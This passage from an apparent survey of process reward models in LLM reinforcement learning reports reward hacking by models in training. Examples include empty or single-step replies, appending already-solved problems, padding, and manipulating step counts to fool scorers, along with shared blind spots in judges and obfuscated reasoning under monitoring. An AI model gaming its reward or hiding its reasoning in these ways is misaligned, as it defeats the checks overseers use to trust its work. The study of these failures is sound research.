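| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changing a solution's style barely affects either PRM's scores, which is the correct behavior. Both PRMs handle broken logic much less reliably, and their failures differ. A false assumption lowers the score from Skywork's PRM very little. It often lowers the score from Qwen's PRM by the full 1.0, but many solutions lose almost nothing. For swapped questions, the paper's text and averages conflict. According to the text, Skywork's PRM catches most of them, with a typical fall of about 0.8, and Qwen's misses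 most. The averages, however, show the larger fall for Qwen's.

Small changes in score are also not always a failure of the PRM. ProcessBench includes many solutions that were already wrong before the edit, and if the PRM gave one of them 0.2, the edit can't lower its score by more than 0.2.

The researchers also ran an automated search for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked very well against a smaller Skywork PRM but had little or no success against the two larger PRMs.

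### Training on the score alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, without checking the final answers. One run used Qwen's PRM and another used the smaller Skywork PRM, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

With the Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%, and the model's solutions became elaborate but wrong. With Qwen's PRM, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had stopped attempting the problems and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because that sentence contains no mistake, its lowest step score is perfect.

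To find out what the Skywork PRM had rewarded, the researchers took the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems and rephrased them, keeping the mathematics the same. Solutions from before training had an average score of 0.246. Those from after training scored 0.641, and the rephrased versions scored 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared with the wording is

(0.641 − 0.472) ÷ (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.43

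The researchers attribute this 43% to style, but rephrasing may lower scores slightly anyway. If it lowered them by 0.02 here, as it did for the larger Skywork PRM in the editing test, the share due to style would be 38%.

The other 57% may not be better reasoning, because rephrasing leaves a solution's length, layout and order of claims largely unchanged, and a model could learn to exploit any of these. Accuracy on the training problems doesn't indicate that reasoning improved.

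Style mattered much more here than in the editing test, where it made almost no difference. This may be partly because the two tests used Skywork PRMs of different sizes. A more general explanation is that GPT-4o made its edits without regard to the score, whereas training reinforces any wording that raises it. A PRM can be insensitive to nearly all changes of wording, and training will still reinforce the few that raise its score.

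The experiment was a hard test for any PRM. A model this small almost never solves AIME problems, so the PRM was mostly ranking wrong solutions against each other, and nothing in the reward favoured right ones. It is unclear how much a better score could have raised accuracy. But training on process scores also went badly on easier tasks, as in the PRM-only runs in *VeriGate* and Fan and colleagues' ungated coding run.

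Li, Wang and colleagues got much better results with the same small Skywork PRM in *Step-GRPO*. They combined its score with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, giving the most weight to correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, while its average PRM score rose only from 0.24 to 0.31. The model could already solve more than a quarter of the problems before this training, so the accuracy reward may not be the only reason for the better results.

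### Other PRMs, other shortcuts

How a model exploits a PRM depends on how the PRM learned to score steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026) compares two PRMs built on the same 14-billion-parameter model and trained on the same PRM800K solutions. The supervised PRM learned from the human labels. The unsupervised PRM used no labels and learned to propose first-error positions that scored well for plausibility. To score them, the underlying language model read about 13 solutions in a row, each with its proposed position, and its probabilities measured how plausible the proposals were together.

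The researchers then trained three models with each PRM as the only reward, using the minimum rule of Cheng and colleagues. They ran each pairing of model and PRM three times, for up to 532 updates on MATH problems.

| Model in training | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty replies from about update 30 | A single opening step from about update 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse within 50 updates | No sign of reward hacking |
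| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred updates | No sign of reward hacking |

The supervised PRM gave empty or nearly empty replies a score of about 0.65, and every model trained on it ended up writing them. The unsupervised PRM led to a milder failure. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, Qwen2.5-7B correctly set out the two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and then stopped, which earned it a score of 0.99.

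The two PRMs differed in their training method as well as their labels. To separate these effects, the researchers trained a third PRM by the ordinary supervised method on labels from the unsupervised one. The model trained on this third PRM's scores wrote its whole solution as one long step instead of writing empty replies, which suggests that the labels mattered more than the method. Why human labels led to the worse failure is still unclear. Skill at finding errors probably doesn't explain it, since the researchers concede that their unsupervised PRM may score below the best supervised ones on ProcessBench.

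Training with either PRM produced higher scores than training with a verifier that checked the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks with the unsupervised PRM, 45.8% with the supervised PRM and 43.2% with the verifier. The supervised PRM's score comes from the last checkpoint before training collapsed, so getting that result requires noticing the collapse in time.

Longer solutions allow other shortcuts. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM that writes out why it accepts or rejects each step and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the solution. The training labels came from a 32-billion-parameter model that checked every solution 16 times, with a majority vote deciding the label for each step. When the researchers used the verdict as the reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model learned to add an unrelated, already solved problem to the end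 of its answer. The PRM judged the added problem instead of the assigned one and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Two rewards that used the step judgments directly had opposite effects on the number of steps. The first was

reward = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × share of steps accepted

Easy steps dilute the effect of a bad one under the first reward, as they do in a plain average, and models trained on that reward broke simple operations into many tiny steps. The second reward divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, and models then put the entire solution into one step.

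Reward hacking can also develop slowly. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to carry out household tasks in a text game, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM scores each action by how often earlier attempts succeeded after taking it. Choudhury suspected that reward hacking is more likely when a PRM is trained on too few attempts, and investigated this with PRMs trained on 10,000 and 70,000 attempts. With the 10,000-attempt PRM, the model's success rate peaked at 82% and began to fall toward 70% after 400 training steps, while the process reward kept rising.

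### Why scores and accuracy come apart

One cause is that a PRM learns from different solutions from those the model eventually writes. In ordinary data, a sentence like "let's solve this step by step" is a good step that comes before actual work. A reply that consists only of this sentence is rare or absent, so the PRM has little basis for scoring it.

Such guesses matter because training amplifies the ones that are too high. A PRM that badly overrates only one in every 1,000 of a model's solutions would score very well on a benchmark. But in the comparison of supervised and unsupervised PRMs, each update used eight solutions to each of 64 problems, or 512 in all. With this PRM, the chance that at least one is overrated would be 1 − 0.999⁵¹², or 40%, and over ten updates it would be more than 99%. Each time this happens, training makes similar solutions more likely.

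The other cause would remain even if the PRM scored every step accurately. A valid first step deserves a high validity score whether or not anything follows it. It may also deserve a high value score, since a model that continued from it might well succeed. Neither score measures whether the solution is finished, so a model that writes one good step and stops is exploiting how the researchers turned step scores into a reward.

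These causes need different fixes. Training the PRM on the model's latest solutions can correct wrong guesses, but unfinished solutions will keep earning high rewards unless something else in the reward requires a complete answer.

### DeepSeek's reasons for leaving PRMs out

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in developing R1, its 2025 reasoning model, but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the decision from DeepSeek's report. In general reasoning, DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a separate retraining process. For R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, the company used only fixed rules that checked the answer and the format.

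DeepSeek had similar trouble with a learned reward for helpfulness. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), models exploited biases in that reward, which could hurt their performance on complex reasoning.

The word "inevitably" is too strong given the later evidence. Two of the three models trained on the unsupervised PRM finished without any sign of reward hacking. But those runs lasted 532 updates on models with at most 7 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero had about 660 billion and trained for roughly 198 hours on 512 GPUs. A longer run gives a model more opportunities to find a weakness in the reward.

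Company researchers have since published some positive results, although on small models. *ScalePRM* came partly from Amazon, and IBM researchers worked on a method that checks steps by rule. Both projects trained models with 7 billion parameters. In *Step-GRPO*, published in 2026, Li and colleagues still describe the use of PRMs for reinforcement learning in commercial systems as limited, which they attribute mainly to reward hacking and cost.

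### Remedies tested in training

The simplest remedy is to give no reward unless a reply contains exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. Rahman and colleagues used this rule to stop their model from adding solved problems to its replies. With the rule in place, training on the PRM's scores reached an average accuracy of 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers. The PRM was twice the size of the model being trained and had learned from a still larger one, so it could pass on knowledge that an answer check can't.

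The reward in that comparison used only the final verdict. The researchers also tested a version that used the step judgments, so that rejected steps in a successful solution earned no reward and accepted steps in a failed one received no penalty. This version scored about three points higher than the verdict alone on three benchmarks. However, it needed a further penalty to stop the model from inflating the number of steps, and rules like these block only the shortcuts that researchers have already seen.

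Checking some of the final answers has had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues prevented collapse in their main experiments by checking a tenth of the problems. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* repeated the checks with its supervised PRM, but all three models still collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier than it had without the checks. The researchers suggest that checking more answers, or giving the checks more weight, might have helped.

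*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the training method of the same name, reports better results from combining answer checks with a 120-billion-parameter language model's judgment of whether the reasoning was consistent. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, the combination raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

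Updating the scorer during training has more support. Choudhury alternated between training the PRM on new attempts and training the agent on the PRM's scores. Within each round, success rose and then levelled off as the agent began to exploit the scores. Over three rounds, the success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. The later rounds also gave the agent more training, so the retrained PRM may not account for all of the gain. But Cui and colleagues found a similar benefit when they compared updated and fixed reward models directly. RL Tango, which Yang and colleagues describe in their survey, trains the model and a step verifier together and rewards both according to final answers.

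A second scorer can reveal when a model is exploiting the first, as one did in *VeriGate* after training. This is harder to do during training. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the same data, and all their scores kept rising while the agent got worse. Scorers that learn from similar data in the same way tend to share weaknesses. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different strengths, but did not train a model on such a combination.

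Agreement among a model's own answers is an even weaker check. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded answers that matched the majority of 16 attempts, training went well for about 150 steps and then collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Steps that a program can check

In some fields, a program can check the steps, which leaves no learned scorer to exploit. Chess is one such field because an engine can evaluate any position. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first taught models to write their analysis in a fixed format. For each of three candidate moves, the model states details such as what the move captures, how play might continue and the chance of winning. During reinforcement learning, a program checks these claims against the rules and the engine's analysis, and the model earns a reward for accurate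 claims as well as for a good final move.

The table compares this with training only on the final move. Coverage is the share of the engine's top moves that the model considered, and consistency is how often the model chose the move it had rated highest in its own analysis.

| Model and training | Best move found | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format training only | 21.2% | 20.7% | 96.1% |
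| Then reward for the move | 53.4% | 30.2% | 72.1% |
| Then reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 44.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format training only | 21.5% | 22.6% | 97.8% |
| Then reward for the move | 54.1% | 38.5% | 31.2% |
| Then reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 50.8% | 98.5% |

Models trained only on the final move learned to find good moves, but their written analysis became unreliable. The Llama model trained this way contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. Checking the claims prevented this and had almost no effect on accuracy. Padding the analysis also adds little to the reward, because the reward is a weighted average over a fixed list of claim types.

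The researchers found a similar pattern in grade-school mathematics with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. Final-answer accuracy was about 76% with either reward. With training on checked claims, 90.5% of the stated calculations were correct, compared with 65.8% with answer-only training, and the final answer matched the reasoning 88.9% of the time instead of 62.1%. The paper's abstract describes answer-only training as making the arithmetic worse, but its own figures show that the arithmetic improved slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%, while consistency between the reasoning and the final answer clearly declined.

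These measures are close to what the model was rewarded for, so large gains on them are not surprising. In a more independent test, three language models rated the clarity of chess analyses from equally accurate models. They gave the checked version of Qwen3-8B 3.4 out of 5 and a model trained only on moves 2.6. But the model trained only on moves had not learned the fixed format, which may account for some of the difference.

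In a less artificial case, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained a model to judge the risk of bias in clinical trials. Official guidelines divide this task into a series of questions and specify which combinations of answers mean low, moderate or high risk. The reward covered each answer as well as the final rating. Accuracy was higher than with a reward for the rating alone on all three test sets. The largest gain was from 81.5% to 87.9%, and the other two were 2.1 and 3.9 points.

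The medical method uses a fixed comparison to check claims against reference answers, which Llama 3.1 405B produced from its reading of a paper. A model in training can't raise its score through persuasive wording, but it can still learn the errors in those answers. The chess program instead checks claims against the position itself.

Formal proofs come closest to a complete check. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses Lean to check each proof step during training and reports better results than outcome-only training in most settings. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply Lean to logic puzzles in ordinary language. The model writes separate arguments that a statement is true, that it is false and that the premises don't settle it, then chooses an answer. Lean checks the proofs for the first two, and the credit applies only to that part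 of the text, so a sound proof can earn credit even if the model's final answer is wrong.

Across three models, average accuracy was 1.8 to 6.4 points higher than with the strongest comparable method. But the full system also lets the model repair failed proofs when it answers test questions, so the gain does not come from training alone. Lean checks only the formal version of a puzzle, so a valid proof can support the wrong conclusion if the translation from ordinary language is wrong. Lean does not check the third argument, that the premises leave the matter open.

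## Do step rewards make reasoning more faithful?

A program can check a claim about a chess position or a formal proof, but for most written reasoning, researchers rely on judges, usually other language models. Researchers often call reasoning "faithful" when the judge approves it. Most use the word to mean grounding, and some use it to mean validity. Few test causal faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects what produced the answer.

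### Right answers without a derivation

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes "miracle steps" in solutions from models trained on final answers. These are sudden jumps to the right answer that nothing earlier in the solution justifies, and the researchers suspect that the model often remembers the answer. They use a reward model that grades the whole solution against a rubric for that problem, so an unjustified jump lowers the reward even when the answer is right. The paper reports that miracle steps became much rarer after training with this reward.

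Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by eleven leading models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a right answer as a shortcut if the model guessed, recalled or searched for it where the problem called for a derivation. By this standard, the share of right answers that were shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

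A panel of three language models judged the solutions by vote, and no model judged its own. The panel agreed with specialists' labels on 75% of about 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it raised false alarms. But that balance depends on how common shortcuts are. With these error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever they made up less than about 30% of solutions, and the rates for ten of the eleven models are below that. The panel's false-alarm rate also clearly varies, since it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than the reported ones.

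The audit also counts some valid reasoning as a shortcut. In one example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, about 200,162, tests nearby odd numbers and finds six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the search replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the model's check proves its answer.

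The audit compares finished models without varying their training, so it cannot establish that answer rewards cause shortcuts. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini used fewer shortcuts, but Claude Opus 4.8 used more than Opus 4.7. The strictest instruction to avoid shortcuts reduced their rate from 22.3% to 6.9%, but the models mostly gave up instead of finding a derivation. The share of problems with a right answer and no shortcut fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. A reward that penalises shortcuts might likewise remove poor solutions without adding sound ones.

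### What training on answers alone changes

A direct test has to judge the same model before and after training. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on questions about Wikipedia passages and on logic questions from exams. They counted a reasoning step as grounded if the supplied text states or logically implies it. Two language models judged the steps, and the table gives the average percentage that each judge accepted as grounded.

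| Model size | Judge | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer reward plus PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 1.7 billion | Gemma-4-31B | 68.2 | 64.8 | 74.1 |
| 4 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 4 billion | Gemma-4-31B | 74.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| 8 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| 8 billion | Gemma-4-31B | 78.4 | 77.5 | 79.8 |

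Training on answers alone lowered grounding slightly in the largest model and more in the smallest, but raised it slightly in the middle one.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a clearer decline in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions from supplied documents, then used Qwen3-32B to judge whether its reasoning about news articles was supported by those articles. As training on outcome rewards continued, the articles supported more of the final answers, but fewer solutions had reasoning in which every sentence was supported.

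That measure is sensitive to length. If each sentence has a 10% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, 35% of ten-sentence solutions will have no unsupported sentences, but only 4% of thirty-sentence ones will. Reasoning that grew longer during training would therefore score worse even if its sentences were as reliable as before.

In mathematics, by contrast, Ye and colleagues found in their audits that fewer of the right answers had flawed solutions after outcome training. The difference fits Uesato and colleagues' argument that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. A model that misreads a news article can often still pick out the right name or remember the answer, so the outcome reward does less to discourage the misreading.

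How much a model learns from an answer reward therefore depends on whether ungrounded answers are marked wrong. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) presents puzzles designed so that they are. A typical puzzle gives a chain of comparisons between restaurant prices and asks for the price of one dish. In half the puzzles, the researchers removed a necessary link, so the right response is "Unknown". A program checks the final response but not the written steps, so the test measures only whether answers depend on the premises.

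Ordinary GRPO failed on these puzzles. All three Qwen models, with up to 3 billion parameters, learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half the puzzles. The same training worked much better when it began with easier puzzles. The 3-billion-parameter model then reached 94.1% and the 1.7-billion-parameter model 97.1%, although the 0.6-billion-parameter model still failed. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of sampled ones raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 99.3%, but the other two only to 65.7% and 60.6%. Neither remedy used a learned score for steps. Once the models could solve some of the puzzles, rewarding their answers was enough to teach two of the three to recognize when the premises settled the question.

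### Rewarding supported sentences

Most documents do not come with such controlled questions, so Nie and colleagues reward the sentences themselves. Their method, FaithRL, uses HHEM-2.1, an existing detector of unsupported text, to compare each sentence of the reasoning with the document. A correctness gate then decides how the result counts:

wrong answer: −1 for every sentence

right answer, unsupported sentence: −1

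right answer, supported sentence: +1, minus a penalty if it repeats earlier content

The advantage of each token is its reward minus the average reward of all tokens in the group. Suppose a group has two solutions, each with four sentences of equal length. The first has the right answer but contains one unsupported sentence, and the second has the wrong answer. If we ignore the answers themselves, the average reward is −0.25. The three supported sentences in the right solution each get an advantage of +1.25. The unsupported sentence gets −0.75, the same as every sentence in the wrong solution.

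Because −1 is the lowest reward, an unsupported sentence can never get a positive advantage. This is stricter than a gate on the whole solution, which usually still reinforces the bad steps in a correct solution. But FaithRL, like ordinary outcome training, penalizes the supported sentences in a wrong solution.

The sentence reward led to padding. When asked whether the director of *Wild City* or of *Codine* was born earlier, the 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly restated who had directed which film. It mentioned both birth dates but never compared them. The document supported most of these sentences, so they earned reward without helping to answer the question.

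To discourage this, the researchers compare each sentence with the earlier ones. If it means nearly the same thing as one of them, its reward falls by 0.2 for each time the solution has restated that sentence, to a minimum of zero. A second penalty covers repeated phrases. Zero is still better than −1, so training can still reinforce padding when many answers are wrong. If the last sentence of the right solution in the example were a restatement with a reward of zero, its advantage would be about +0.38 before the second penalty.

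FaithRL also changes which solutions the model trains on. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, the method keeps the text before it and has the model write a new continuation. Both versions enter the group. If the original earns −1 and the new one +1, their effects on the shared opening cancel out, while training discourages the old ending and reinforces the new one. Sullivan and Koller proved that GRPO already derives step credit from shared openings, and FaithRL creates these openings deliberately. If a solution has no unsupported sentence, the model writes another from scratch to keep the number of samples constant.

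For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new version received a higher reward than the original in 83% of cases. Unsupported content still appeared in 61% of the new versions, compared with 88% of the originals.

The next table shows how much each part contributed. The figures are averages over five sets of document questions. Qwen3-32B judged whether the document supported the final answer, and accuracy is the word overlap with a reference answer.

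| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Supported answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| Outcome reward only | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without new continuations | 67.2 | 54.3 |
| FaithRL without the repeated-phrase penalty | 74.1 | 54.7 |
| FaithRL without the restatement penalty | 77.9 | 61.1 |

Without the new continuations, the share of supported answers was almost the same as before training and about ten points lower than with the outcome reward alone. The sentence rewards alone therefore cannot explain the improvement, although accuracy still rose without the continuations. The outcome-only result is a weak baseline because accuracy fell by six points, which should not happen when training on right answers.

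That table concerns final answers. To assess the reasoning, Nie and colleagues compared models before and after FaithRL training on news questions, again with Qwen3-32B as the judge. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly, the share of unsupported sentences in its reasoning fell from 21.03% to 7.52%. For Qwen3-1.7B, which had less room to improve, the share fell from 8.26% to 5.40%. These are large relative reductions, and the judge was not the detector that supplied the reward. But the comparison included neither a model trained only on outcomes nor a version of FaithRL without new continuations, so the contribution of the sentence rewards is unclear.

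Pham and colleagues make the cleaner comparison between training with and without step scores. They add the share of steps that a PRM accepts to the answer reward, even when the answer is wrong. Compared with training on answers alone, this raised grounding by 9 to 11 points in the smallest model, about one point in the middle one, and two to three points in the largest. The two larger models gained less than two points over their scores before training. Training on answers alone had slightly lowered grounding in the largest model, so part of the PRM's effect there was to make up for that loss.

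Answer scores improved too. For the largest model, the score on questions about Wikipedia passages rose from 60.2 with the answer reward alone to 63.5 when the PRM was added. But the process reward and the judges' measure are both averages over steps, so a model could raise both by adding easy steps to offset a bad one.

### Medical criteria and reference calculations

In medicine, sound reasoning also requires looking for the right evidence and checking that it applies to the patient. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) turned these requirements into 15 yes-or-no criteria. They first designed 26 criteria with clinicians, then a language model merged overlapping ones and rewrote unclear ones, and a medical expert edited the result. One criterion is almost entirely about grounding and requires every cited passage to support its claim. Others test whether a search targets a specific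 gap in knowledge, or whether the model compares a study's patients with the patient in the question.

The models in training, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answer exam questions by searching medical texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marks each step against the criteria that apply to it, so an early search is not penalised for failing to weigh evidence that the model has yet to find. Each step's score is then compared with those of other steps that followed similar search results:

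advantage of a step = outcome advantage + 0.05 × step advantage

The method applies the step term to both right and wrong answers. But it adds the term after normalisation, as PROGRS does, so the small weight keeps the term's effect small.

For the larger model, the average score on the five groups of criteria rose from 35.1 to 50.7. Giving the process score to whole attempts instead of single steps raised it only to 42.2. Average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks was 61.2%, compared with 56.5% after training on outcomes alone. The smaller model's accuracy improved from 41.0% to 47.8%. The accuracy figures do not depend on the judge's opinion of the reasoning, so training must have changed more than the style of the text.

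The criteria scores are harder to interpret because they came from the same judge that supplied the rewards. When the researchers left one group of criteria out of the smaller model's training, its score on that group usually fell by eight or nine points, while most of the other scores fell much less. The model had largely learned the particular behaviours that earned reward. One criterion rewards visible self-correction, where the model names a tempting first idea, gives the clue that rules it out and then drops the idea. A model could satisfy this by inventing a first idea that it never seriously considered.

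Step rewards can also make reasoning less valid. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Their process reward is the share of steps whose calculations match a reference solution, with a penalty for writing many more steps than the reference. They tested accuracy on 1,319 problems but examined the reasoning on only 45, split equally among easy, medium and hard.

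| Reward | Right answers | Valid solutions out of 45 | Steps matching the reference | Average difference in number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 | 64% | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 27 | 84% | 3.5 |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 18 | 77% | 3.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, step-only training produced more valid steps and solutions closer in length to the references, but the paper's results show the opposite. Step-only training produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid solutions. It also produced the lowest share of matching steps, even though the reward was meant to increase that share. According to GPT-4o's classification of the errors, these long solutions often contradicted themselves. The paper does not specify who judged validity.

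The gap between 10 and 27 valid solutions is too large to be explained by the choice of problems, but the gap between 10 and 18 could be chance. Each reward had only one training run, so even the larger gap might not recur if training were repeated. If it does, a small reward for the answer can make the steps more valid, perhaps because a solution that wanders or contradicts itself is less likely to reach the right answer.

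### Judges with the same habits as the scorer

A language model that learns to get high scores from one scorer may also get high scores from a similar judge, whether or not its reasoning has improved. The four training studies differ in how well they control for this.

| Study | Source of step scores in training | Judge of the reasoning afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | HHEM-2.1 | Qwen3-32B |
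| Pham and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, trained on labels from three language models | Qwen3.5-27B, which supplied some of those labels, and Gemma-4-31B |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | The same model |
| Palandye and colleagues | Reference calculations | Not stated for validity; GPT-4o for types of error |

The second judge in the *GRACE* experiments is less independent than it seems, because it is a Gemma 4 model and another Gemma 4 model helped label the PRM's training data. *FaithMed* also uses Gemini 3 Flash as a check, and it gave the trained model nearly the same average score as the original judge did. But confirming the improvement would also require its scores for the untrained model, and the two judges come from the same model family. *FaithMed*'s case studies compare five pairs of responses, chosen to show good reasoning from the trained model and poor reasoning from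 the untrained one.

Judges also make mistakes on difficult cases. Pham and colleagues built a test of 437 solutions on which language models had disagreed, and had people label every step. On a scale where 100 is perfect, Qwen3.5-27B scored 74.6 at finding ungrounded steps, Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5, and their own 4-billion-parameter model, trained for the task, scored 68.6. Ordinary solutions should be easier to judge, but reinforcement learning will favour ungrounded steps that the scorer misses. If the judge misses them too, measured grounding rises without real improvement.

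Earlier results give reason to take this seriously. Tiwari and colleagues traced part of one rise in PRM scores to style. In *VeriGate*, a second PRM gave very low scores to solutions from a model trained only on the first PRM's scores. PROF used a more independent judge, Claude, which had no part in the training scores, but the measured improvement was small.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

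Even a perfect judge of whether a step is grounded in the supplied passages could not tell whether the step contributed to the answer. Pham and colleagues distinguish these two properties, and one of their examples illustrates the difference. Qwen3.5-27B has to name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. It writes that the club, IF Brommapojkarna, is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and it gives the right airport. The step is true but ungrounded, because none of the supplied passages includes Bromma's location. It may still accurately describe how the model found the answer.

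A grounding reward discourages the model from writing that sentence. The model might respond by relying on the passages, as the researchers want, or it might keep using its memory and write something the passages support instead. Either response raises the grounding score and can lead to the right answer, but the second makes the text less causally faithful than before. Baker and colleagues found that rewarding how reasoning looks can make it less informative (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025).

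To test whether a model uses its written reasoning, researchers need to change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. In the face-mask problem from Uesato and colleagues, the model works out that a man uses six masks a day, then doubles this to get 12. A researcher could change "six" to "five" and let the model continue. An answer of 10 would mean the model used the written number. An answer of 12 with no comment on the change would suggest it got the answer in some other way. If the model pointed out the error and corrected it, the test would be inconclusive, so a useful experiment needs many problems and several kinds of change.

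To evaluate step rewards, researchers would have to run this test on models that differ only in whether training included those rewards. None of the four training studies reports such a comparison. The closest is an analysis by Nie and colleagues, who hide sentences one at a time and measure how much less predictable the final answer becomes. They pick the sentence with the largest effect, find the earlier sentence that most affects that one, and repeat this until they reach the document. For correct answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, FaithRL reduced the share of unsupported sentences along this path from 19.28% to 5.04%.

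This is better evidence than a count over all sentences, since it leaves out sentences irrelevant to the answer. But the search always finds a most influential sentence, even if the influence is slight, so it does not measure whether answers came to depend more on the reasoning. It also favours sentences that state the answer early. Hiding "so it must be Stockholm" would make "Stockholm" less predictable even if the model had settled on the answer before writing any reasoning.

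A second experiment tested whether mistakes in the text correspond to real misunderstandings. The researchers took correct answers with unsupported reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions designed to trigger the same mistake. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them. That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers generated five questions for each case and kept the one the model got wrong most often. They also didn't compare the result with equally difficult questions based on supported sentences.

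The same questions are more useful for comparing training methods. The share of supported answers was 52.9% after outcome training and 65.5% after FaithRL. This lead of 12.6 points is larger than the 6.5-point lead on the original news questions, which suggests that some of the unsupported sentences reflected real misreadings and that FaithRL made these less common. This result does not show that the new reasoning produces the new answers, because training could have improved the model's reading and its written explanations separately.

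Searches are an exception, because the model's query determines which texts it receives. When *FaithMed* rewards a more precise query, it rewards text that affects the evidence available for the answer. The model's later explanation of how it weighed the evidence may not affect the answer, and the same judge may approve of the explanation whether or not the model relied on it.
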